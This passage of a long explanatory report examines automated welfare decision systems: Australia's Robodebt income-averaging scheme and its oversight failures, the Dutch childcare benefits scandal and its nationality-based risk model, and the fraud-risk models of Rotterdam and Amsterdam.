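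Glenn wrote that without such modelling the department could not say how many debts were wrong, or by how much, and he suggested that it test a large sample. This warning, on page 8, is hard to reconcile with his statement on the first page of the executive summary that the debts were accurate.

The investigation improved how Human Services treated people. The department put a telephone number on its letters, sent them by registered post and stopped adding the 10% penalty automatically. It also required a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt, but staff involvement did not supply the missing evidence of fortnightly income. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in about 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

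### What the departments told the Ombudsman

Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman's office asked in writing for any advice on averaging, the department at first sent only the new, favourable opinion. The office then learned from another document that the plan had once required new legislation, and asked about it. On 1 March, Social Services handed over both opinions and falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

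Glenn's office had two conflicting legal opinions more than a month before it published its report, and his staff did not find the favourable one convincing. A draft discussed whether averaging was lawful, but Glenn left this out. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public servant* quotes his explanation that "we couldn't land a crisp, contrary view". The royal commission thought he should have considered getting outside advice, or at least recommended that Human Services get it.

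Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, agrees that the Ombudsman's office deserved strong criticism, but asks whether staying silent about the law was a mistake it was entitled to make. Glenn's uncertainty was a good reason not to declare the scheme unlawful, but a much weaker reason to leave out the doubts about its legality, which he could have reported without resolving.

Human Services also influenced the wording of the Ombudsman's report. One official told colleagues that commenting on the draft was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022). Jason McNamara, a senior department official, agreed that one of the department's edits was meant to make a sentence less scathing. He called the practice quite normal and said the Ombudsman had been free to reject the suggestions. Agencies need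 a chance to correct mistakes about themselves, but this department was also withholding information that the Ombudsman needed to judge its suggestions.

### How officials used the report

In a letter included in the published report, the head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, said his department was satisfied that the scheme met legislative requirements, though he had not checked. Both departments then cited the report, including his assurance, to defend Robodebt. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, cited the report when a Senate committee criticised the scheme. In early 2018 officials told his successor, Michael Keenan, that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's ability to determine debts accurately.

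This is an unusually clear example of officials using an oversight body's finding to deflect further oversight. The finding helped Robodebt survive, though it came two years after ministers approved the scheme and so cannot explain why they adopted it. Officials could now attribute the claim of accuracy to an independent investigator, and few people would have noticed how heavily he had qualified it. The royal commission concluded that the report "did more harm than good" by shielding the scheme's defenders from criticism. Glenn's silence about the law was also easy to mistake for approval. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission's 2026 report describes his investigation as finding Robodebt consistent with legislative requirements.

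The Ombudsman's office missed a second opportunity in 2019. Michael Manthorpe, by then the Ombudsman, drafted a follow-up report with a section on whether the scheme was lawful. Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell at Human Services, wrote to him on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might affect a court case. He removed the section. On 27 March Leon received draft advice from government lawyers that the woman suing the department had good prospects of winning. She did not correct what she had told Manthorpe.

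The published version of *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019) called the process fairer and more transparent. It reported that the share of debts the department reduced or cancelled after people got in touch had fallen from about 16% to 8%. But this measure missed wrong debts that nobody challenged. When Human Services wrote to 114,653 people about their right to a review, 707 asked for one.

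### Tribunal decisions that nobody else could read

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could examine the evidence afresh and set aside the department's decision. The first tier heard social security cases in private, usually without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then take the case to a second tier, which usually published its decisions.

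In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024) counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging. About 114 others accepted averaging in the circumstances of their cases. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission found that these 114 decisions had not considered the law that might make averaging unlawful.

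The most important decision came on 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn's report. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, had asked Human Services to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two questions unanswered. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to demand.

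Human Services' lawyers saw no grounds for appeal, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes. Tribunal members did disagree, as the department argued, and first-tier decisions did not bind later cases. An appeal could have settled the disagreement, but neither department pursued one to a decision. In May 2018 a lawyer advised against appealing another loss because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

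The tribunal therefore helped many of the people who appealed to it, but nobody else. Each successful appeal corrected one debt, and later appellants had no way of learning about it. Human Services did not tell tribunal members about Carney's ruling in later cases, although as a government litigant it was required to. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read the ruling. The Ombudsman's office seems not to have known about the tribunal's decisions.

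### How two court cases ended averaging

A Federal Court judgment would have been public and much harder to ignore. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the court to review her debt, and Human Services recalculated it five days after she filed. The royal commission concluded that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. Recalculating one person's debt cost the government little and could leave the court with nothing to decide.

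Deanna Amato brought a similar case in June. By then government lawyers had advised the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, but the department took five months to send the request. That year Stuart Robert, the minister responsible, publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics that the royal commission said he knew could not be right. He said Cabinet solidarity obliged him to defend government programmes, but the commission responded that it did not oblige ministers to make false statements.

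On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law. In October the department's barristers wrote that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. Robert ordered officials to stop relying on averaging on 8 November and announced the change on 19 November. Eight days later the government consented to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid.

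Lawyers began a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, on the day of Robert's announcement, so it did not cause the change. But it helped people who had not sued get redress. The Canberra Times reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and puts the settlement at $1.2 billion. Most of that sum was refunds and cancelled debts, not compensation for harm.

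### Compensation and accountability

A second settlement provides $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September 2026 that the payments were due by the end of the year and that the government planned a law to exempt them from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Money cannot repair all of the harm. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them under Robodebt, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

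Individual officials waited years for a decision about their conduct. In April 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the decision. The investigation that followed ended in March 2026 with the findings against Wilson and Mark Withnell, who had misled Social Services in 2015. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Neither Wilson nor Withnell was referred to prosecutors, partly because some of the admissions investigators had obtained were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

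### What has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations specifically about automation. It recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would explain in plain language how their systems work, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit these systems. Such a body could have demanded the test of a large sample of debts that Glenn only suggested.

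Reform of automated decision-making has been slow. The government was still proposing changes in 2026, and that March the independent MP Kate Chaney called in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

The government has done more to repair the older safeguards. A bill described in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* would widen the Ombudsman's powers and require officials to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman.

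A new tribunal has replaced the old one. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and can send important cases to a senior panel, whose rulings most other members must take into account. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal, thinks these changes would probably have exposed Robodebt's illegality in 2017. He concedes that the department could still have avoided a panel ruling, much as it tried to avoid a court ruling in Masterton's case. But the president must report systemic problems even if no one has won a test case.

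Australia has returned to automated welfare penalties under another programme, the Targeted Compliance Framework, which can stop jobseekers' payments if they miss appointments or other requirements. The government began suspending some of the most severe penalties more than two years ago because the computer system was riddled with errors and social security policy had not been applied correctly. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported on 20 October that these penalties would resume the following week. The employment department said it was making the "necessary IT changes" and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates objected that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions. The department may have fixed the faults, but outsiders cannot know that without test results. A wrongly stopped payment can leave someone without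 money for rent or food before an appeal is heard.

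## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefit as fraudsters, and it demanded large repayments from others over small mistakes. The practice became a public scandal in 2018 and led the government to resign in January 2021. The authority used an algorithm's risk scores to choose which applications to check, so many accounts blame the algorithm, but an official decided every case it selected. MiDAS in Michigan and Robodebt in Australia, by contrast, often produced debts without an official's decision.

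### How small mistakes became large debts

The Netherlands introduced the benefit in 2005. It covers between a third and 96% of the cost of registered childcare, and the poorest families get the largest share, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority's benefits office pays the money in advance and works out the final amount after the year ends. Parents who received too much must pay back the difference.

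Paying claims before checking them made the system easy to abuse. In the "Bulgarian fraud", a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The benefits office had already focused more on fighting fraud from 2011 because of political choices, and it did so even more after this case. It also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud detection methods. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive, since the office gained from demanding repayment whether or not the parent had done anything wrong.

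Until the end of 2019 the office also applied the law very strictly. According to the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), an official could stop the benefit and reclaim it if some information was missing or if the parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it, or €9,000, but the parent pays only €800 of the remaining €1,000. A proportional rule would cover 90% of the €9,800 the provider received, or €8,820, so the parent would have to repay €180. Under the strict reading, the parent had no right to any benefit and had to repay all €9,000, which is 50 times as much.

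A second rule made these debts harder to repay. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, the office also assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could not repay in instalments. Amnesty International says the office used this threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The office replaced case review of those requests with a fixed threshold, without using an algorithm.

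### How the model chose applications

The benefits office used its "risk classification model" for childcare and rent benefits from April 2013 to November 2019. SyRI and the fraud models of Rotterdam and Amsterdam were separate systems. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's (2021) explanation to parliament, staff gave the model thousands of applications that officials had already checked and found correct or incorrect. The model identified features that were more common among the incorrect applications and gave the most weight to those that best separated the two groups. For example, if errors were more common when a family lived far from the childcare centre, a distance of more than 10 kilometres might raise an application's risk score.

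Staff later added to the training data applications that the model had selected and others chosen at random. Including random cases was a sensible precaution, because the model's own selections provided no information about errors in the applications it passed over. But the random cases could not correct wrong labels. The ministry acknowledged that officials had wrongly cut benefits when the office failed to record a parent's documents properly. If such a case entered the training data as an incorrect application, it would have made the model more likely to select similar parents.

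The model used several dozen inputs. For childcare benefit, these inputs included income, age, number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, the type of childcare and existing benefit debts. *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, a table of the inputs used each year, also lists the number of people registered at the applicant's address. Each month the model gave every draft decision a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

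One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. The ministry said it included this input because of the Bulgarian fraud and because employees had found that people without Dutch nationality sometimes had trouble applying and made more errors. The second reason supports helping people with the form, not delaying their money. The input lost its predictive value over time, and staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

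Removing the citizenship input did not make the model neutral. Another input measured how long someone had held a Dutch citizen service number, "to determine how long someone has been in the Netherlands". The ministry told parliament in April 2022 that this input could also be linked to nationality, which made it a proxy. In one month of 2019, after the citizenship input had been removed, people without Dutch nationality were still over-represented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. So were single parents, families with incomes below €20,000 and people living in cities. The ministry attributed part of this pattern to people on low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

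### What the reviewing official saw and could change

The computer approved low-scoring applications, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. An employee told the Dutch data protection authority that reviewers received the top 100 each month. The office's later figures work out at about 370 childcare cases a month. The ministry says the number depended on how many staff were available.

The reviewing official did not see the score or know why the model had selected the case. The benefits system did show the applicant's nationality, because foreign nationals qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. The official checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong. A new applicant received no money during the review, which sometimes took several months. Someone already receiving benefits kept the old amount but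 had to wait for any increase, so Amnesty International is only partly right that selection immediately suspended payments.

The official could then raise, reduce or stop the benefit, or leave it unchanged. *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an analysis that the benefits office published in January 2024, gives the results for childcare benefit from 2014 to 2019:

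| Official's decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the benefit | 10,181 | 39% |
| Reduced it | 6,155 | 24% |
| Left it unchanged | 7,866 | 30% |
| Raised it | 1,813 | 7% |

Officials therefore did not simply confirm what the model had flagged. Hiding the score also kept them from deferring to it, which is the usual form of automation bias. But officials who did not know what had looked suspicious could not tell parents which point to explain. The office later designed a replacement that shows both the official and the applicant why it selected a case, and tried it on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021.

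The table also does not show that the model was right 63% of the time. Officials wrote to ask for evidence in 18,306 childcare cases and received none in 7,946 of them. In 6,699 cases they stopped the benefit after such a letter without sending a reminder. As with Robodebt, a lack of response did not prove that a claim was false, but under the strict reading a missing document was enough to stop the benefit entirely.

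### What the tax authority said about the model

When the government introduced the model, its claims were about fraud rather than neutrality. In 2013 it presented the model to parliament as one of its measures against organised benefit fraud, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency. The agency later described the model's purpose as protecting parents from errors and large repayments. In February 2024 a parliamentary inquiry accepted that the model was originally meant to find errors, but concluded that the agency had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud when using it.

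Concerns about discrimination arose almost at once, when the deputy national ombudsman questioned the model's use of citizenship in 2013. After the benefits office explained it, the deputy said the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. That was a reason to measure the rules' effect on different groups, but the office evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money it brought in. It did not properly examine whom the model was selecting until the end of 2019. The office approved a data protection assessment of the model only in March 2021, after it had stopped using it.

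In July 2017, four years after the model was introduced, the tax authority made a clear claim of neutrality that was false. It told the data protection authority, which was following up a tip-off, that it did not use nationality as a criterion for extra checks on childcare benefit. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this answer had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator continued to face delays in getting answers. The Ministerie van Financiën's internal note *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* records that the regulator had to set a formal deadline of 20 September 2019 for an overdue reply.

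In August 2021 the government offered Amnesty International a narrower defence, saying that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International rightly replied that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, even if the model does not distinguish between other countries. In a letter that November, the ministry relied on statistics instead, explaining that staff had kept only inputs with predictive value, but an input that predicts errors can still discriminate.

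### The data protection findings

The data protection authority published its conclusions in July 2020. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, it found that the benefits office had broken the law in three ways:

- It had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, which it did not need.
- It had used citizenship as an input to the risk model.
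- It had used nationality to look for organised fraud.

The authority found the second and third practices discriminatory as well as unlawful. Nationality can legitimately affect eligibility for the benefit, because foreign nationals must live in the Netherlands lawfully to qualify. But the model did not check whether they did. It treated everyone without Dutch citizenship as a higher risk, including people entitled to the benefit.

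The tax authority said the model had used citizenship since 2013, but the regulator could confirm this from documents only from March 2016 onward. In July 2013 an employee asked for a monthly list of all applicants' nationalities, to spot sudden increases in claims from one group. The employee later deleted the searches, citing privacy rules, so the regulator could not establish how often the office had run them or what it had done with the results.

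In December 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the data. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that discrimination must play no part in people's dealings with the government, Nextens reported. The benefits office had already stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law.

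### How much of the blame belongs to the model

Amnesty International argues that the model amounted to racial profiling, because it treated non-Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and nationality is closely linked to ethnicity. In its view, using citizenship this way reveals a belief that foreigners are more likely to cheat. The model and the harsh recovery rules also hit people with low incomes hardest. These people often belonged to ethnic minorities, so their disadvantages compounded.

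The citizenship input cannot explain all the unequal treatment, however. The model scored someone with Dutch and Moroccan nationality the same as someone with only Dutch nationality, but the government admitted in January 2021 that parents with dual nationality had also been more likely to be investigated. Other inputs may have worked as proxies, and officials who searched for fraud by hand also used nationality.

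These officials worked in or alongside a team called CAF, which the tax authority set up in 2013 to find people who organised fraud for others. CAF often investigated childcare providers, and parents who used a suspect provider came under suspicion too. In August 2017 the national ombudsman found that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. In another case, described by Amnesty International, officials received a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality and chose to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

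The model influenced some of the manual investigations. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that the office had not used the model in its CAF investigations, then corrected this in April 2022. The Ministerie van Financiën (2023) summarised a review by the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found that risk scores had helped to prompt several group investigations. In one, of 41 people, officials stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. The consultants could not reconstruct every use of the scores because the office had kept no record of occasional requests for them.

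A simple calculation helps to separate the model's contribution from that of the law. A parent's expected loss from the monthly checks is

P(selected) × P(official finds a fault, if selected) × amount lost for that fault

Suppose the model has a 5% chance of selecting the parent who underpaid by €200, and an official who reviews the case has a 20% chance of noticing the underpayment. The parent's expected loss under the strict reading is then 0.05 × 0.20 × €9,000 = €90. For an otherwise identical parent with a 1% chance of selection, it is €18. Under a proportional rule, the losses would be €1.80 and €0.36. In this example, the model makes one parent's expected loss five times the other's, so it does more to explain which parents suffered. The law makes both losses 50 times larger, so it does more to explain how badly they suffered.

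The benefits agency's 2024 study tested how officials treated people after selection, not whether the model had selected the right people. Agency staff compared 1,200 cases that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. Officials had telephoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. When a childcare applicant did not reply to a request for evidence, officials sent a reminder in 32% of the model's cases and 7% of the others. Two outside professors checked the design and results, but the comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. If officials treated everyone they checked equally harshly, a model that sent them more single parents and foreign nationals still harmed those groups more.

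The model probably did not select most of the recognised victims. By January 2024 the government's compensation agency had recognised as victims 4,451 of the 20,022 childcare applicants whom the model had selected between 2014 and 2019. That is about a tenth of the 44,000 parents compensated by June 2026. The comparison is rough, because the counts are more than two years apart and the first count omits 2013 and some of the group investigations. But the model also worked only on provisional awards, so it did not choose whom the office checked after the end of the year.

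Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and concluded that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. Accounts of the scandal differ in how much they emphasise the model, and the evidence favours those that put the most weight on the strict reading of the law and the politics of fraud.

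### Why appeals and warnings did not help

Parents could object to a decision and then go to court, but of the 20,022 childcare applicants the model selected, only 1,559 objected and 200 went to court. Objections took an average of 118 days and court appeals 292 days, during which parents still had to pay for childcare.

For years the Council of State, the highest administrative court in the Netherlands, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. It changed its position only in October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed proportionate repayment demands. Until then, an appeal to the courts could correct a factual error but not the rule that caused most of the damage. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, the report that led to the government's resignation. It blamed the administrative courts as well as ministers, officials and parliament.

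Parents who did fight a demand often could not find out what they had done wrong. According to Amnesty International, the benefits office consistently refused to explain which information was false or which document was missing. It withheld documents from parents' case files, and some parents later received files with large parts blacked out. As in Australia, the burden of proof was on people who could not see the evidence against them.

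Warnings from inside and outside the benefits office had little effect, even though none of them depended on understanding an algorithm. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the office, advised that it had wronged parents in one of the group investigations and should compensate them. Her superiors set the advice aside. In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the national ombudsman and the Court of Audit, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble.

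### The dispute over who was a victim

Late in 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. It had expected several thousand victims, but by June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation. Five years later, that number had reached 44,000.

The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the parents compensated as victims had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the investigation, which drew on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. The compensation scheme had recognised these parents because the tax authority had apparently stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. But according to NRC, the authority's record of sent letters showed that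 many of them had received one. Officials warned of this from the beginning. State secretaries knew about the record but blocked its use, partly because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. Government auditors confirmed earlier in 2026 that the record was accurate.

The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It said nobody could reach a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file, and that there had been a "widely shared assumption" that the record was incomplete. It had therefore decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter.

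That was an understandable reaction to years in which the office had believed almost nothing parents told it, but it repeated part of the original mistake. Officials again made decisions about individuals without looking at evidence the government already held, although this time the error favoured the parent. NRC's figure also needs careful interpretation, because the scheme recognises harm from the system's harshness as well as from officials' bias. A parent who received a letter could still have lost a full year's benefit over a small error, and only a review of the files could show how many of the 20,000 had lost benefits this way.

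If the figure is right, about 24,000 of the compensated parents were genuine victims. The model had selected 4,451 of the recognised parents, so it would have selected at most about 19% of the genuine victims.

The overpayments could be large. In July 2026 the Midden-Nederland district court found that a family that had received nearly €700,000 was, "with the knowledge of today", not a victim, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026). By September the government had finished almost all its full assessments of parents' claims, according to its progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Correcting the errors would therefore mean reopening closed files.

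### The state's liability to children

Other families may have received too little. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to three children whose mother had lost her childcare benefit. Over eight years the state had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her, and the family twice lost its home, according to *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026). She later got back almost €200,000, all of which went towards her debts. Two of the children had received €8,000 each under a separate scheme, and the third €6,000.

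The state admitted liability to the mother but argued that this did not extend to her children. The court agreed that it did not extend to them automatically, because the rules on childcare benefit protect the parent who applies, but found that the state had breached a separate duty of care. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court reasoned that the tax authority had taken new benefits to pay off old debts, so the debts kept growing, and that it should have foreseen the family's serious financial need. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child also required it to weigh the children's interests. An official who checked only whether the mother met the legal conditions would never have considered those interests.

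The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling does not make the state liable to every affected child. It has not yet set the damages, because other problems in the family may also have harmed the children. It urged the two sides to settle. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about the ruling to the state secretary for finance on 3 December. Sandra Palmen, the lawyer whose advice the benefits office set aside in 2017, now holds that post.

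## Dutch fraud-risk models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Most of what is known about the childcare benefits model comes from the finance ministry's own explanations, but Rotterdam and Amsterdam let outsiders examine their models directly. Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and Amsterdam tested its model on new applications in 2023. Both models were decision support because officials carried out the investigations and decided what happened to someone's benefit.

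### What Accenture promised Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the city's fraud-risk model in 2017, and the city took over development in 2018. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), an investigation by WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, quotes Accenture's 2017 promises of "unbiased citizen outcomes" and "a fair distribution of welfare". Accenture made these claims of objectivity when the city adopted the model, so they may have helped to sell it.

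The city later gave a different reason. *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Leijten and Bruins Slot, 2022), a member of parliament's questions with the interior minister's answers, records that Rotterdam considered the model efficient. The city said it could not check every recipient within a year or two, and that the model spared people with low scores some paperwork. It stressed that an employee always did the actual investigation.

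Rotterdam kept case review and continued to select some people at random or by theme, such as all men in one postcode. Oversight was weak in the approval of the model before use and in later audits.

### How a caseworker's note became a number

The model turned 315 inputs into a risk score between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship and about 20 measures of language. Race and place of birth were not included, but poor Dutch is a proxy for ethnicity. According to Braun, Constantaras and colleagues' *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions and each correcting errors left by the trees before it. On average, the city selected about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients for investigation. Some only had to show documents, but investigators searched the homes of others.

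Fifty-four of the inputs were caseworkers' opinions on matters such as a person's appearance or ability to persuade others. The software recorded the comment field as 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if it was empty, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" counted the same as a note that they did. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would be used to calculate a fraud score.

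A blank comment field could also raise a person's risk score. Braun and colleagues found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to receive comments on matters such as their attitude, and that the lack of comments slightly raised the score of a hypothetical Arabic-speaking migrant.

The journalists also started with a typical Rotterdam-born man of 30, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, with higher numbers meaning greater suspicion. Making him a migrant who spoke Arabic and not Dutch moved him up 3,396 places. Living with roommates in a mostly migrant neighbourhood added 5,245, bringing him to 25,456. The danger zone began at about 27,000. A caseworker's doubt that he would find a job added another 3,290 places and moved him into it, but nobody could have told from the score alone that an official's opinion had made the difference.

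### What the reconstruction found

Rotterdam gave the journalists the code, its own evaluations and eventually the model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts of the data and accidentally left the underlying records in the charts' source code. The records covered 12,707 people and contained no names or other direct identifiers.

Braun and colleagues first compared the scores of actual groups, such as men and women. They then made two copies of the data, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, and scored both. This second test separates the effect of gender from the effects of factors correlated with it.

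People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in the high-risk group as people who had. Changing only that input still made them more than 1.5 times as likely to be in the group, and changing all the Dutch-language inputs together raised the ratio to 2.2. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to be flagged. Parents were about twice as likely as non-parents to be flagged, but mostly because of other characteristics they shared, since having one child had only a small effect by itself. A hypothetical migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

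These results show that the model gave some groups higher risk scores, but not whether it made more errors about those groups. The city withheld the outcomes of past investigations, so the journalists could not calculate false positive rates or check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often.

The evidence that the model was inaccurate was stronger. Youth raised the risk score more than anything else, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the city's random checks. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Given the 21% rate, that implies about 32% of the people it selected would have broken a rule and roughly two-thirds would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who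 reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the model was even less useful for finding fraud, because a violation could also be an honest mistake on a form.

### Why Rotterdam stopped

In 2021 the city's independent auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in *gekleurde technologie* that nobody could trace the ethical choices behind the model, that recipients could not see how it had affected them, and that low literacy might act as a proxy. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. That year a city councillor, Richard Moti, still insisted there was "no bias in both the input and output".

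The city had reason to know otherwise. The model's code included a test for over-represented groups. Officials never ran it, but they had run similar tests and found that some groups were over-represented. They changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. (Braun and colleagues date the suspension to mid-2021, while the WIRED article dates it to late 2021.) Rotterdam later acknowledged that the model could never be completely free of bias. The journalists published their findings in 2023, so they did not cause the suspension, although some later accounts credit them with it.

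Opinions differ on whether a better choice of inputs would have been enough. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, reported the advice of a panel convened by the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit. The panel accepted profiling under strict conditions and alongside random checks. It would allow age and missed appointments as inputs, but not gender, postcode, low literacy, assertiveness or professional appearance. It also thought Rotterdam's type of model was too complex to explain to the people it selected. The panel would allow more profiling if the purpose were to help people correct their claims. This distinction is sensible because much of the harm came from what investigators did after the model selected someone.

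### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid such mistakes. Caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find nothing wrong more than half the time. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

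Amsterdam also claimed objectivity for its model before it had live results. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city did not use these claims to remove people from the decision. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

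The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Before the pilot, the city tested it on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and men 14% more likely than women. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones.

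### Choosing a measure and reweighting the data

The size of the gap depends on the measure. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, so that no group would bear more than its share of needless investigations. This is related to the false positive rate as follows:

share wrongly flagged = false positive rate × share of the group with nothing to investigate

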